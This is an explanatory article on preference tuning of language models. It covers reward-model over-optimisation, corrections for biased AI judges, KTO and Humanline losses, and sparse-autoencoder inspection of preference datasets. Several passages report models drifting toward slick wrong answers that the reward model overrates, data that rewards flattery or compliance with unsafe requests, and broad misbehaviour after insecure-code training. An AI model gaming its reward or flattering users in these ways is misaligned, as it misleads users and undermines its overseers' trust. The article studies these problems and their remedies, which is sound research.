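Reward models also mispredict some choices of the people they learn from. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose comparisons they were trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. These errors matter more the harder the language model is trained to raise its reward score, because it moves toward responses the reward model overrates.

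A small calculation shows how this can happen. Let the reference model give an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% and a slick but wrong answer 0.1%. Their true values to people are 0, 2 and −2. The reward model gets the first two right but scores the slick answer at 4. Lowering β, which weakens the KL penalty, has this effect on the average answer:

| Setting | Average score from the reward model | Average true value |
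|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| β = 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| β = 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.53 |
| β = 0.25 | 3.93 | −1.87 |

The score rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then collapses. Researchers call this over-optimisation. An error on one response in a thousand barely matters at the start, and a test on the reference model's own answers would probably miss it. By the last row, however, the slick answer makes up 97% of the output.

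A stronger penalty limits the damage, but when Ouyang and colleagues raised it to repair losses on other benchmarks, the reward fell significantly and two reading-comprehension scores never fully recovered. Collecting new human comparisons of the tuned model's answers addresses the problem more directly, because people then see the slick answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected some for InstructGPT, but most of their comparisons were of answers from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning.

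### Correcting an AI judge

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, so many developers now have a language model judge answers instead. The widely used dataset *UltraFeedback* (2023) is an early example. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), several models supplied four answers to each prompt, GPT-4 scored them, and the common version of the dataset pairs the best answer with another chosen at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) also uses a large model as its annotator, but states that it does not aim to fully replace human preferences.

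AI judges tend to be biased toward longer answers, answers listed first and answers from models similar to themselves. To test the effect of length bias, Xia and colleagues adjusted a small judge to favour longer summaries until it agreed with their trusted labels only 63% of the time. A model trained by DPO on a mixture with 20% trusted labels produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 71.8% of the time, compared with 81.6% for a model trained only on trusted labels.

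Their remedy, debiased DPO, has the judge label the trusted pairs as well, which shows how far the two sources differ:

```
corrected loss = (AI-label loss on the large set)
                 − (AI-label loss on the trusted pairs − trusted-label loss on the trusted pairs)
```

The same idea works for a simple percentage. Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer in 68% of 10,000 pairs. On 200 pairs that people have also judged, the AI picks the longer answer in 70% and people pick it in 55%. The AI's bias is about 15 points, so the corrected figure for the large set is 53%. If the responses in the two sets come from different models, the method also weights the human-judged pairs so that they resemble the large set.

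The small sample limits the precision of the correction. If people and the judge disagreed on a quarter of the 200 pairs, the standard error of the corrected figure is about 3.4 points, hardly better than the 3.5 points from using the 200 human judgments alone. If they disagreed on only 15%, and the judge picked the longer answer in each of those cases, the standard error falls to 2.6 points.

Debiased DPO raised the win rate for summaries from 71.8% to 74.6%, closing just under a third of the gap to training on trusted labels alone. It closed about a third of the gap in dialogue, with a judge biased toward its own style, and about half in a task on positive film reviews, with a judge biased toward the first answer. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the smaller differences could partly be due to chance.

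Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, accept some of the judge's bias in return for less noise. At each training step their method combines three gradients, meaning the directions in which different labels would move the model's weights:

```
g = (1 − a − b) · g(AI labels, small set) + a · g(human labels, small set) + b · g(AI labels, large set)
```

The remaining bias is (1 − a) times the judge's own. Setting a = 1 removes it entirely, as earlier corrections did, while a = 0 and b = 1 trusts the judge completely. With a very large AI-labelled set, the value of a that minimises the expected squared error is

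```
a = B² / (B² + S/n)
```

B is the size of the judge's bias, n is the number of human-labelled examples in the step, and S is the noise in the human gradient that the judge's labels on the same examples don't explain. If B² = 0.01 and S = 1, ten human labels give a = 0.09 and a thousand give a = 0.91. So the method relies mostly on the judge until there are enough human labels to measure its bias well, and then relies mostly on those labels. It adjusts a and b automatically during training.

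In one test, 1% of the pairs kept their original, trusted labels and the rest were labelled by a simulated judge that was wrong 20% of the time. The resulting reward model was right on 77% of new pairs, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the trusted labels alone. The judge's errors were random and didn't favour length or flattery, so the test provides little evidence about systematic bias. A second test used real reward models as judges, with 5% trusted labels. With a judge that agreed with the trusted labels 74% of the time, ABC-Align reached 78%, compared with 68% for pooling all the labels. With a judge that had random weights, ABC-Align scored 71% and pooling scored 55%. The 71% is odd because falling back on the trusted labels would explain only 66%, which is what those labels achieved on their own.

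### How much human judgment remains

People ranked every comparison used to train InstructGPT's reward model. In the newer experiments, the share of trusted labels is 1–10% for ABC-Align's reward models, 5–30% for its DPO models, and 20% by default in debiased DPO. Even these figures overstate the share of labels that came from people. Xia and colleagues took their trusted labels from other AI models in all three tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 in place of people for summaries and dialogue. ABC-Align's DPO test treats UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels as human.

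Its reward-model tests use the Skywork dataset of Liu and colleagues, which lists people as the annotators for 13,930 of 81,973 pairs, or 17%. If 5% of the pairs keep their labels, fewer than 1% of all the pairs have a trusted label that traces back to a person. In nearly half of those 13,930 pairs, the preference follows from a rule that refusing a harmful request is better than complying, and answering a harmless one is better than refusing. These experiments are good evidence that the corrections can move a model from one judge's preferences toward another's. It is still largely untested whether the corrections work as well with people, who disagree with one another and make mistakes.

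People still help build larger datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a dataset of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated by people and AI models together. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this data did better on average than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model.

Human judgment can also influence a dataset when people adjust its AI labels. The reward model ArmoRM labeled most of the first Skywork dataset, and it often scored answers from a small Llama model above answers from much larger ones. Liu and colleagues thought this was a mistake, so they subtracted 0.1 from the small model's scores and 0.05 from those of one larger model to make the order match what they expected. They did not search for the best adjustment sizes. Through these changes, a few people's expectations about which model writes better helped decide which of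 several hundred thousand pairs went into the dataset.

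## Loss functions modelled on how people weigh gains and losses

In the Bradley–Terry formula, people's choices are noisy, but a one-point advantage in reward affects them equally whether it makes a good answer better or a bad answer less bad. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people weigh gains and losses differently when deciding about money. Since 2024, researchers have built parts of this theory into the loss functions used to fine-tune language models.

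### Prospect theory

According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they already have. A loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. People also show diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. The value of an outcome z, measured from the reference point z₀, is

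```
v(z) = (z − z₀)^0.88             if z ≥ z₀
v(z) = −2.25 × (z₀ − z)^0.88     if z < z₀
```

The numbers 0.88 and 2.25 are medians from Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, and individuals vary. With these numbers, a gain of $10 has a value of 10^0.88 ≈ 7.6 and a loss of $10 has a value of about −17.1. A gain of $20 has a value of about 14.0, which is less than twice the value of a $10 gain.

People also distort probabilities. The theory replaces a probability p with a weight:

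```
w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)
```

*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) lists Tversky and Kahneman's estimates of γ as 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. At 0.61, a 1% chance of winning counts as 5.5% and a 99% chance counts as 91%. When a gamble has several possible gains, the weighting function applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount. For example, if a gamble pays $100 with probability 0.2 and $50 with probability 0.6, the function overweights the extreme $100 prize, at w(0.2) = 0.26, and underweights the moderate $50 prize, at w(0.8) − w(0.2) = 0.35.

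Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, describe a gamble that wins $100 with probability 0.8 and loses $100 otherwise. It is worth $60 on average, but most people would give it up for far less. With the median parameters, its subjective value is 0.607 × 57.5 − 0.257 × 129.5 ≈ 1.7, the same as that of receiving about $1.80 for certain.

### Human-aware losses

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, carried the theory over from money to text. In place of dollars they used DPO's implied reward, r. They call a loss "human-aware" if it has this form:

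```
r(x, y) = l(y) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))
loss    = average over the data of  a · v(r(x, y) − z₀)  +  C
```

Here z₀ is the average implied reward of some set of comparison responses, and v is any function that never decreases. The function v, the scaling factor l, the weight a and the constant C can depend on the data but not on either model. The name is an analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms, and Ethayarajh and colleagues don't claim that a simple formula captures human behaviour.

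DPO qualifies because it measures the preferred response's implied reward as a gain over that of the rejected response, which is the reference point z₀. The value function is log σ, and a is −1.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, also qualifies. For each token, PPO computes the ratio q of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under a recent copy. It also estimates an advantage A, which is how much better than expected the token turned out. Training then maximises

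```
min( q · A,  clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )
```

where clip moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, raising q from 1 to 1.2 improves the objective, but raising it further adds nothing. With A = −1, lowering q below 0.8 adds nothing. Clipping was originally a way to keep training stable. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) clips in the same way but gets its advantages by sampling several answers to a prompt, subtracting the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, and dividing by the standard deviation.

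For PPO, the implied reward is log q, the reference point is zero, and the value function is an exponential with a cap for good tokens and a floor for bad ones. The definition is loose because it requires neither loss aversion nor diminishing sensitivity. Below PPO's cap, each further gain counts for more than the last, which is the opposite of what Tversky and Kahneman found.

By definition, a human-aware loss must have the same value whenever the tuned and reference models are identical, whatever that model is. Two older methods don't meet this requirement. Conditional supervised fine-tuning labels training answers as good or bad and later asks the model for a good one, and SLiC adds an imitation term to a loss on pairs of answers.

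Ethayarajh and colleagues compared these two methods with DPO and a form of PPO on seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those that supervised fine-tuning would use as targets. The human-aware losses did at least as well as the others at every size, but the difference was significant only in models with 13 billion or more parameters. In models with up to 7 billion, none of the four methods improved much on supervised fine-tuning alone.

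The team ran PPO on a fixed dataset, with a reward of +1 for every preferred response and −1 for every rejected one. Unusually for PPO, the runs used no learned reward and generated no new answers. PPO matched DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, though it was unstable and sensitive to its settings. If such crude rewards are enough, yes-or-no judgments of individual answers might replace comparisons between them.

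### From the value function to KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains a model on single responses that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable. Ethayarajh and colleagues derived it by changing the 1992 value function in three ways.

They first replaced the power 0.88, which makes training numerically unstable, with the logistic function σ. It has a similar S shape, flattening for both large gains and large losses. A number β sets how quickly it flattens.

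DPO compares a response with one rejected alternative, but KTO assumes that people compare it with everything the model might have written. KTO therefore sets its reference point, z₀, to the average implied reward of those responses, which is the model's KL divergence from the reference model.

Finally, they replaced the loss-aversion factor of 2.25 with two adjustable weights, λ_D for desirable responses and λ_U for undesirable ones. The resulting loss for one response is

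```
desirable:     λ_D · (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))
undesirable:   λ_U · (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r)))

with r = log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) and z₀ = KL(π ‖ π₀)
```

If β = 0.1, both weights are 1, and a desirable response has r = 15 when z₀ = 5, its loss is 1 − σ(1) ≈ 0.27. A change to the model that adds 10 to both r and z₀ does not change the loss, while one that adds 10 to r alone lowers it to about 0.12. The model therefore has to learn what makes this response good instead of drifting from the reference model in general.

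Computing z₀ exactly would mean sampling many responses at every step. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased, but Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that a person's reference point would be too, since people give too much weight to what they have seen recently.

Training treats z₀ as fixed when computing each update, so z₀ affects only how much each example counts. An example's weight is proportional to σ(1 − σ), where σ is the sigmoid of β(r − z₀). This product is 0.25 at the reference point and only 0.018 when β(r − z₀) is 4 or −4. DPO instead gives large weights to its worst mistakes, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 4 points has a weight of 0.98. KTO's small weights far from the reference point help when a label is wrong, but they may also prevent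 the model from ever learning an example that is correct but hard.

DPO and KTO also handle disagreement between raters differently. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the reference model gives A a probability of 0.2. At β = 1, the best DPO policy raises A only to 0.27, so the model still usually gives B, the minority's choice. KTO with equal weights keeps raising A's probability. At the more usual β = 0.1, however, DPO would raise A to 0.94, and the model would still favour B only if the reference model favoured it by more than about 58 to 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues also acknowledge that many theories of fairness would reject always siding with the majority.

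### How well KTO works

After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, although its training data split each pair into separate good and bad answers. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO did better than DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. Models trained with DPO alone tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. The smaller Pythia models showed no significant difference between KTO and DPO.

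KTO might have benefited from data that originally came in pairs. To check, the researchers discarded up to 90% of the desirable answers for the 7-billion-parameter Llama, leaving one good answer for every ten bad ones, and raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate. The model still outperformed its DPO counterpart. In another test on Mistral-7B, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%, and KTO still outperformed DPO.

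People judged one pair of models, the KTO and DPO versions of Mistral-7B. On 214 prompts, they preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own 72.9% of the time, and DPO's 62.1% of the time. When GPT-4 was the judge, the rates were 65.2% and 60.0%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. GPT-4 agreed with the human judgments only about two thirds of the time.

Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a reason for the larger gap among people. Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt. This constant is harmless in DPO, but it can turn losses into gains if the reference point stays fixed. A model can therefore predict people's choices correctly without capturing how good the answers seem to them.

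The most informative experiments changed the loss itself. A 7-billion-parameter model called Zephyr trained on UltraFeedback with these results:

| Loss | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mixed reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, no reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, flattening for gains only | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, bad answers weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |

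The S shape clearly helped here, but loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory, did not. KTO weights good and bad answers equally by default. Doubling the weight on bad answers, the setting closest to the human figure of 2.25, lowered the score on mixed reasoning by 22 points. For most tasks, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting good answers slightly more, after adjusting for how many there are of each kind. They expect loss aversion to be more useful where avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic output.

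A larger comparison found much less difference between losses. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics five times each with DPO and 19 alternatives, including KTO. None was significantly better than DPO. In a separate comparison across model sizes, KTO led DPO by 2 points at 1.5 billion parameters but trailed it by nearly 4 points at 7 billion. The best method at 7 billion was SimPO, which has no reference model and had been significantly worse than DPO at 1.5 billion.

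Li estimates that the choice of loss changes the score by about 1 point, while the size of the model changes it by about 50. Mathematics problems have definite answers, so this data probably contains less of the disagreement that KTO is supposed to handle well. Even so, KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on the same mathematics benchmark looks specific to one model and dataset.

### Humanline and distorted probabilities

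KTO leaves out probability weighting, on the grounds that people never see the full range of responses a model might give. A year later, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh put it back in to try to explain why online training, in which the model keeps generating new answers for scoring, usually works better than offline training on a fixed dataset.

Liu and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have a distorted impression of how likely a model is to write each response. To maximise the value people perceive, training should sample each response as often as people expect to see it. They prove that if the training distribution has a KL divergence of D from the perceived one, the error in perceived value is at most √(2D) times the largest value any response can have. Online samples come from the current model, so they should be closer to the perceived distribution than another model's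 responses would be. That conclusion depends on the assumed shape of the distortion, which nobody has measured for text.

The same argument suggests that offline data would do if training filtered it to match human perception. Rejection sampling is a standard way to do this. For each token, it draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and rejects the token if π/π₀ < M · U, where M is the largest value the ratio can take. A whole response has a tiny probability, and for tiny p the weight w(p) is close to p^γ. Applying that power to both models gives

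```
reject if  (π/π₀)^γ < M · U
that is,    π/π₀ < M′ · B,     where M′ = M^(1/γ) and B = U^(1/γ)
```

B follows a Beta(γ, 1) distribution. A token whose ratio is a quarter of M′ survives 25% of the time if γ = 1 and 43% of the time if γ = 0.61, so the distortion keeps more of the unlikely tokens. The approximation uses only the end of the curve for rare events. The practical version also tests for ratios that are too large. It leaves rejected tokens in the text but stops them from changing the model's weights.

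Liu and colleagues prove that the clipped part of PPO and GRPO is a special case of this rule. They let B follow a more general Beta distribution and shrink its variance to zero, so that the random threshold becomes fixed. The rule then rejects every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, such as 1 − ε to 1 + ε.

The proof does not fully support the claim that clipping "recovers" a human bias. The variance vanishes only as the parameter that was originally the human γ grows without limit, but for most people γ lies between 0 and 1. The designer can also choose any clipping range, and nothing about human perception implies a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

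The method that Liu and colleagues recommend makes two changes to an existing loss:

- **Syncing.** Every k steps, the reference model takes on the tuned model's weights from just before the latest update, so it stays slightly behind.
- **Clipping.** Training limits each token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before the loss uses it. Losses that already clip, such as GRPO, then clip twice.

They tested the changes on Llama3-8B-Instruct. An automated judge, GPT-4.1, compared the model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rates below include a correction for length:

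| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

Models trained online won 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as models trained offline, and the humanline changes closed that gap using the same offline data. For GRPO, this took less than a sixth of the time that online training needed. Without the length correction, however, humanline raised offline KTO's win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online KTO.

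Data quality also mattered. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model trained using DPO with humanline reached 67% when the training answers came from a smaller Gemma, level with online training, but only 56% when they came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Responses to which the reference model initially assigned very low probability made poor training data.

For mathematics, the team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and rewarded mainly correct answers. Collecting new answers every 64 steps instead of every step made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With the humanline changes, the model solved 59.3% of the problems in the MATH500 test set, the same as with fully online training. Syncing at every step made training collapse, so the team synced every 12 to 24 steps.

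### Is the human bias the cause?

The practical gains seem real, but they are weak evidence for the psychological explanation. Syncing accounts for most of Humanline's improvement, and without it the model did no better than with ordinary offline training. Liu and colleagues justify syncing by saying that people's standards shift as a model improves, which is a claim about reference points, not distorted probabilities. Syncing before the weight update also worked much better than syncing after it, which prospect theory would not predict.

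The mathematics result is even harder to attribute to human perception, because a program can check the answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that reasoning still happens in human language. A simpler explanation is that a recent reference model and a limit on each token's ratio stop old data from changing the model too much. In the instruction-following tests, a reward model chose the better and worse answers and GPT-4.1 judged the results, so no people took part there either.

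KTO's S shape can also be explained without psychology, because a loss function that flattens at both ends gives little weight to mislabelled examples. The shape is not unique to humans either. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) derives a similar curve for an agent that only maximises expected reward, in an environment where falling below some level is an irreversible catastrophe. Near that level the agent gambles, and losses weigh more than gains. The result is not meant to explain human behaviour, but it shows that the curve can arise from the structure of a problem.

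Both methods also assume that people judge text as they judge money. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that the value function for text is "almost certainly different". Liu and colleagues list the same assumption among their limitations and say that measuring how people distort probabilities over so many possible outputs is infeasible. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (2025) traces this distortion to how people encode probabilities and tests the explanation on choices between lotteries. People in those experiments are given the odds, but someone reading a chatbot's answer never learns how probable it was.

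A more convincing test would measure how people perceive gains and losses in text, fit a loss function to those measurements, and compare it with an equally S-shaped loss function not fitted to them. If the fitted version performed better, and by a larger margin for the people whose judgments it was fitted to, the improvement would be attributable to the bias itself. Both teams leave this kind of measurement to future work.

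Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* calls prospect theory "but one possible explanation" and reports Ethayarajh's remark that the Chinese coding model GLM-5 combined online and humanline alignment. *GLM-5* (2026) describes three successive stages of reinforcement learning, with further training to stop the model forgetting earlier skills. The model's performance therefore can't show how much any one part of its training contributed, and it does not replicate the Humanline experiments.

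Win rates are also weak evidence of robust alignment. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then KTO, an AI judge preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 81% of Reddit posts but only 51% of news articles. With DPO in place of KTO, the figure for news articles was 38%. Without supervised fine-tuning, the order on news articles reversed, with DPO at 58% and KTO at 41%.

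## Inspecting and editing what a preference dataset teaches

Bhalla and colleagues have a person review the concepts in the data before training and veto the unwanted ones. A new loss function, by contrast, changes how much each label counts but can't recover the reason for the label.

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 2.15 million example answers from Dolci, an open collection of training data from the Allen Institute for AI, and then ran DPO on Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs. Heuristics and an AI judge produced most of those pairs, so human judgment enters mainly when someone reviews the data.

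### From activations to hypotheses

As a language model reads a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites this list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. In the notation of *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), its first half computes

```
f = ReLU(W x + b)
```

where x is the list of activations, W and b are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second half tries to rebuild x from f. Because only a few entries may be active at once, each entry, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text, such as apologies or bold headings. The autoencoder that Bhalla and colleagues trained has about 65,000 features, of which roughly 128 are active on a typical token.

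Single features can be too narrow to be useful. For example, one might respond to bold text in Markdown and another to bold text in LaTeX. The team therefore grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, which gave 814 groups.

For each preference pair and each group, they count the features that appear in the preferred response, subtract the number that appear in the rejected one, and divide by the size of the group. If a group has ten features related to refusing, and two appear in the preferred response and seven in the rejected one, the score is −0.5. They also sort the pairs into 512 topics and compare the scores inside and outside each topic:

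```
Δ = average score inside the topic − average score outside it
```

If the refusal group averages −0.30 on requests for dangerous instructions and 0.02 elsewhere, Δ is −0.32, which suggests the hypothesis that training on this data will make the model refuse dangerous requests less often. Subtracting the average elsewhere removes tendencies of the whole dataset, such as longer preferred responses that activate more features of every kind. The sorting into topics doesn't use which response was preferred, because otherwise the result would partly reflect how the topics were made. By default, the team's viewer shows only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

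Bhalla and colleagues call this the feature-conditioned view. In their prompt-conditioned view, they select the pairs whose prompts most strongly express some group of features and examine how the preferred responses differ from the rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that also rewards refusing ordinary requests for advice.

To test the predictions, the team compared the model's answers before and after DPO. The feature-conditioned predictions had an R² of 0.9, so they accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed. The prompt-conditioned predictions had an R² of 0.58. Many prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the same autoencoder supplied both the predictions and the measurements, on prompts taken from Dolci.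 If it had no feature for some concept, both would miss that concept.

The search found some pairs in which the preferred response complied with an unsafe request. Others rewarded web links that looked authoritative but often led nowhere, or crude fan fiction that the rejected response had declined to write. One preferred answer to a physics question began by assuring the user that their concern was "profoundly valid".

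### What human labels contain

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had already used sparse autoencoders to describe seven preference datasets, most of them labelled by people. Their autoencoders are much smaller, with 32 features each, about four of which are active for any pair of responses. Their input is the difference between the two responses' text embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred over another of the same length. When used to predict people's choices, the features achieved 67% of the improvement over chance that a full reward model did.

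The datasets' preferences conflicted. On LMArena, a site where the public compares chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of being preferred by 31 percentage points. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered that chance by 14 points. Developers often mix datasets like these, so a reward model trained on the mixture is trained on conflicting preferences about refusal.

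Raters' reasonable choices can also teach a reward model the wrong rule. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of being chosen by 34 points, although three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. The raters were probably penalising irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when it is relevant.

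To correct the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs that most strongly activated the refusal feature, overruling the people who had labeled them. A reward model trained on the edited data chose the right response in 46.2% of cases on a safety test, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its other scores did not change significantly.

*Feedback Forensics* (2025) describes a preference dataset by measuring how strongly raters favour each trait on a list. Raters favoured longer answers in all three datasets it covers, but those on the public arena showed almost no preference for politeness. This method can't detect preferences for traits that aren't on the list. *Inverse Constitutional AI* instead extracts written principles that a language model can use to reconstruct the labels. In a comparison by Movva and colleagues, that approach missed the unsafe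 preferences on LMArena.

### Removing one concept from the reward

After finding an unwanted concept, a person must keep the model from learning it while still letting the model learn the rest. When the reward is a sum of concept scores, each concept multiplies the reference model's probabilities by its own factor, exp(score/β). Subtracting a concept's score from the reward removes its factor. Bhalla and colleagues call this "explaining away" the concept.

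Suppose the reference model is correct half the time and flatters the user 20% of the time, independently of whether it is correct. Let β = 1, and let the reward contain log 4 for a correct answer and log 3 for a flattering one. The weights for correct answers are then 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 if they are plain and 0.1 × 4 × 3 = 1.2 if they flatter. For wrong answers they are 0.4 and 0.3. Dividing by the total of 3.5 gives the probabilities after training:

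| Answer | Before training | Full reward | Flattery term removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Correct, flattering | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, plain | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, flattering | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The model is correct 80% of the time with or without the flattery term in the reward. With the term, it flatters 43% of the time; without it, flattery stays at 20%.

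The result is this clean only because the two concepts are independent. Suppose instead that the reference model still flatters 20% of the time and is correct half the time, but three quarters of its flattering answers are correct. Rewarding correctness alone now raises flattery to 26%, because flattering answers are more likely to be correct than other answers. To get flattery back to 20%, a developer would have to penalise it, which would lower correctness from 80% to 79%. This loss grows as the correlation between the two concepts gets stronger.

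### Four ways to explain a concept away

The most direct approach is to filter the data. Developers can drop pairs in which the concept seems to explain the preference, or they can keep the pairs and exclude only the tokens that express the concept.

Inoculation prompting keeps the training data but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait. Bhalla and colleagues credit it to two 2025 papers, one by Wichers and colleagues and the other, *Inoculation Prompting*, by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its answers, and 60% of the training answers flatter. Ordinary training pushes the model from 20% toward 60%. If an instruction to flatter already brings the model to 60%, training on these examples doesn't push it to flatter more. When developers remove the instruction after training, the model should go back to flattering about 20% of the time.

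Tan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered new questions in English, often in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. In another test, adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour that can follow from training on insecure code, though the model still learned to write such code.

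The instruction has to describe the trait. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention errors in the code gave no protection. Tan and colleagues also taught a small Qwen model to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob". Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after the model had learned them. This supports their explanation that inoculation makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behaviour in every context. But the trait doesn't disappear, and a later prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out the broader misbehaviour.

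Activation steering can edit what a dataset teaches by changing the network's activations during training. Researchers find a direction that represents a trait by averaging the activations over responses that show it and subtracting the average over responses that don't. Adding a multiple of this direction during training makes the trait more likely, so the weights change less to produce it. Researchers stop adding the direction after training. They can also strengthen a wanted trait by subtracting its direction during training, so that the weights must change more to produce it.

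The last method, reward shaping, subtracts the concept's score from the reward. Bhalla and colleagues build this into DPO by adding a term to the loss:

```
loss = −log σ( β · gap + λ · (s(y₊) − s(y₋)) )
```

Here "gap" is the difference between the two responses' log probability ratios in ordinary DPO, s is the score for the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. At the start of training the gap is zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.5. If the preferred response is the more flattering one and the added term is 2, the pair's weight falls to 0.12, because flattery already accounts for the label. If the preferred response is the less flattering one and the term is −2, the weight rises to 0.88, so the model learns most from pairs whose labels flattery doesn't explain.

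### Planted traits and formatting

Bhalla and colleagues first tried the four methods on traits they had planted: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding a position on contested questions, and working the word "goblin" into explanations. To plant them, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite about 5% of the example answers and create new preference pairs for about 5% of the DPO prompts. They planted each trait in the example answers as well as the preference pairs because DPO has trouble teaching a behaviour that the starting model almost never shows. After training on the goblin data, the model mentioned goblins in half of its answers on a set of reasoning tasks.

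All four methods reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts. Token filtering was the least reliable. It suits the goblin trait, which consists of particular words, but cheerfulness and formality affect a whole answer, so removing the most obvious tokens leaves much of the trait in place. The test was fairly easy because the researchers knew which trait to look for and could generate clean examples of it. The direction they extracted for each trait separated responses with the trait from those without it almost perfectly.

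Formatting was a harder test. DPO on the unmodified Dolci data made the model use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. A simple text search can count these, so no AI judge was needed. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best overall, and generally brought formatting back near its rate before DPO with little loss of accuracy. But targeting one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too. A detector trained to find bold text, for example, may partly detect formatted text in general. Single autoencoder features were more specific but removed less of the target formatting, perhaps because each covered only some of its forms.

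### Safety and its price

The unsafe pairs in Dolci had the effect that the feature-conditioned view predicted. DPO made Llama-3.1-8B more willing to answer everything, including harmful requests. The table gives the best setting the team reported for each method, with accuracy averaged over 17 tasks, mostly in reasoning and mathematics:

| Training | Harmful responses | Harmless requests answered | Accuracy |
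|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7% | 88.8% | 40.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 21.7% | 98.8% | 43.4% |
| DPO with 5% of pairs filtered out | 15.6% | 96.0% | 42.9% |
| DPO with steering | 5.9% | 82.0% | 42.8% |
| DPO with reward shaping | 4.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |

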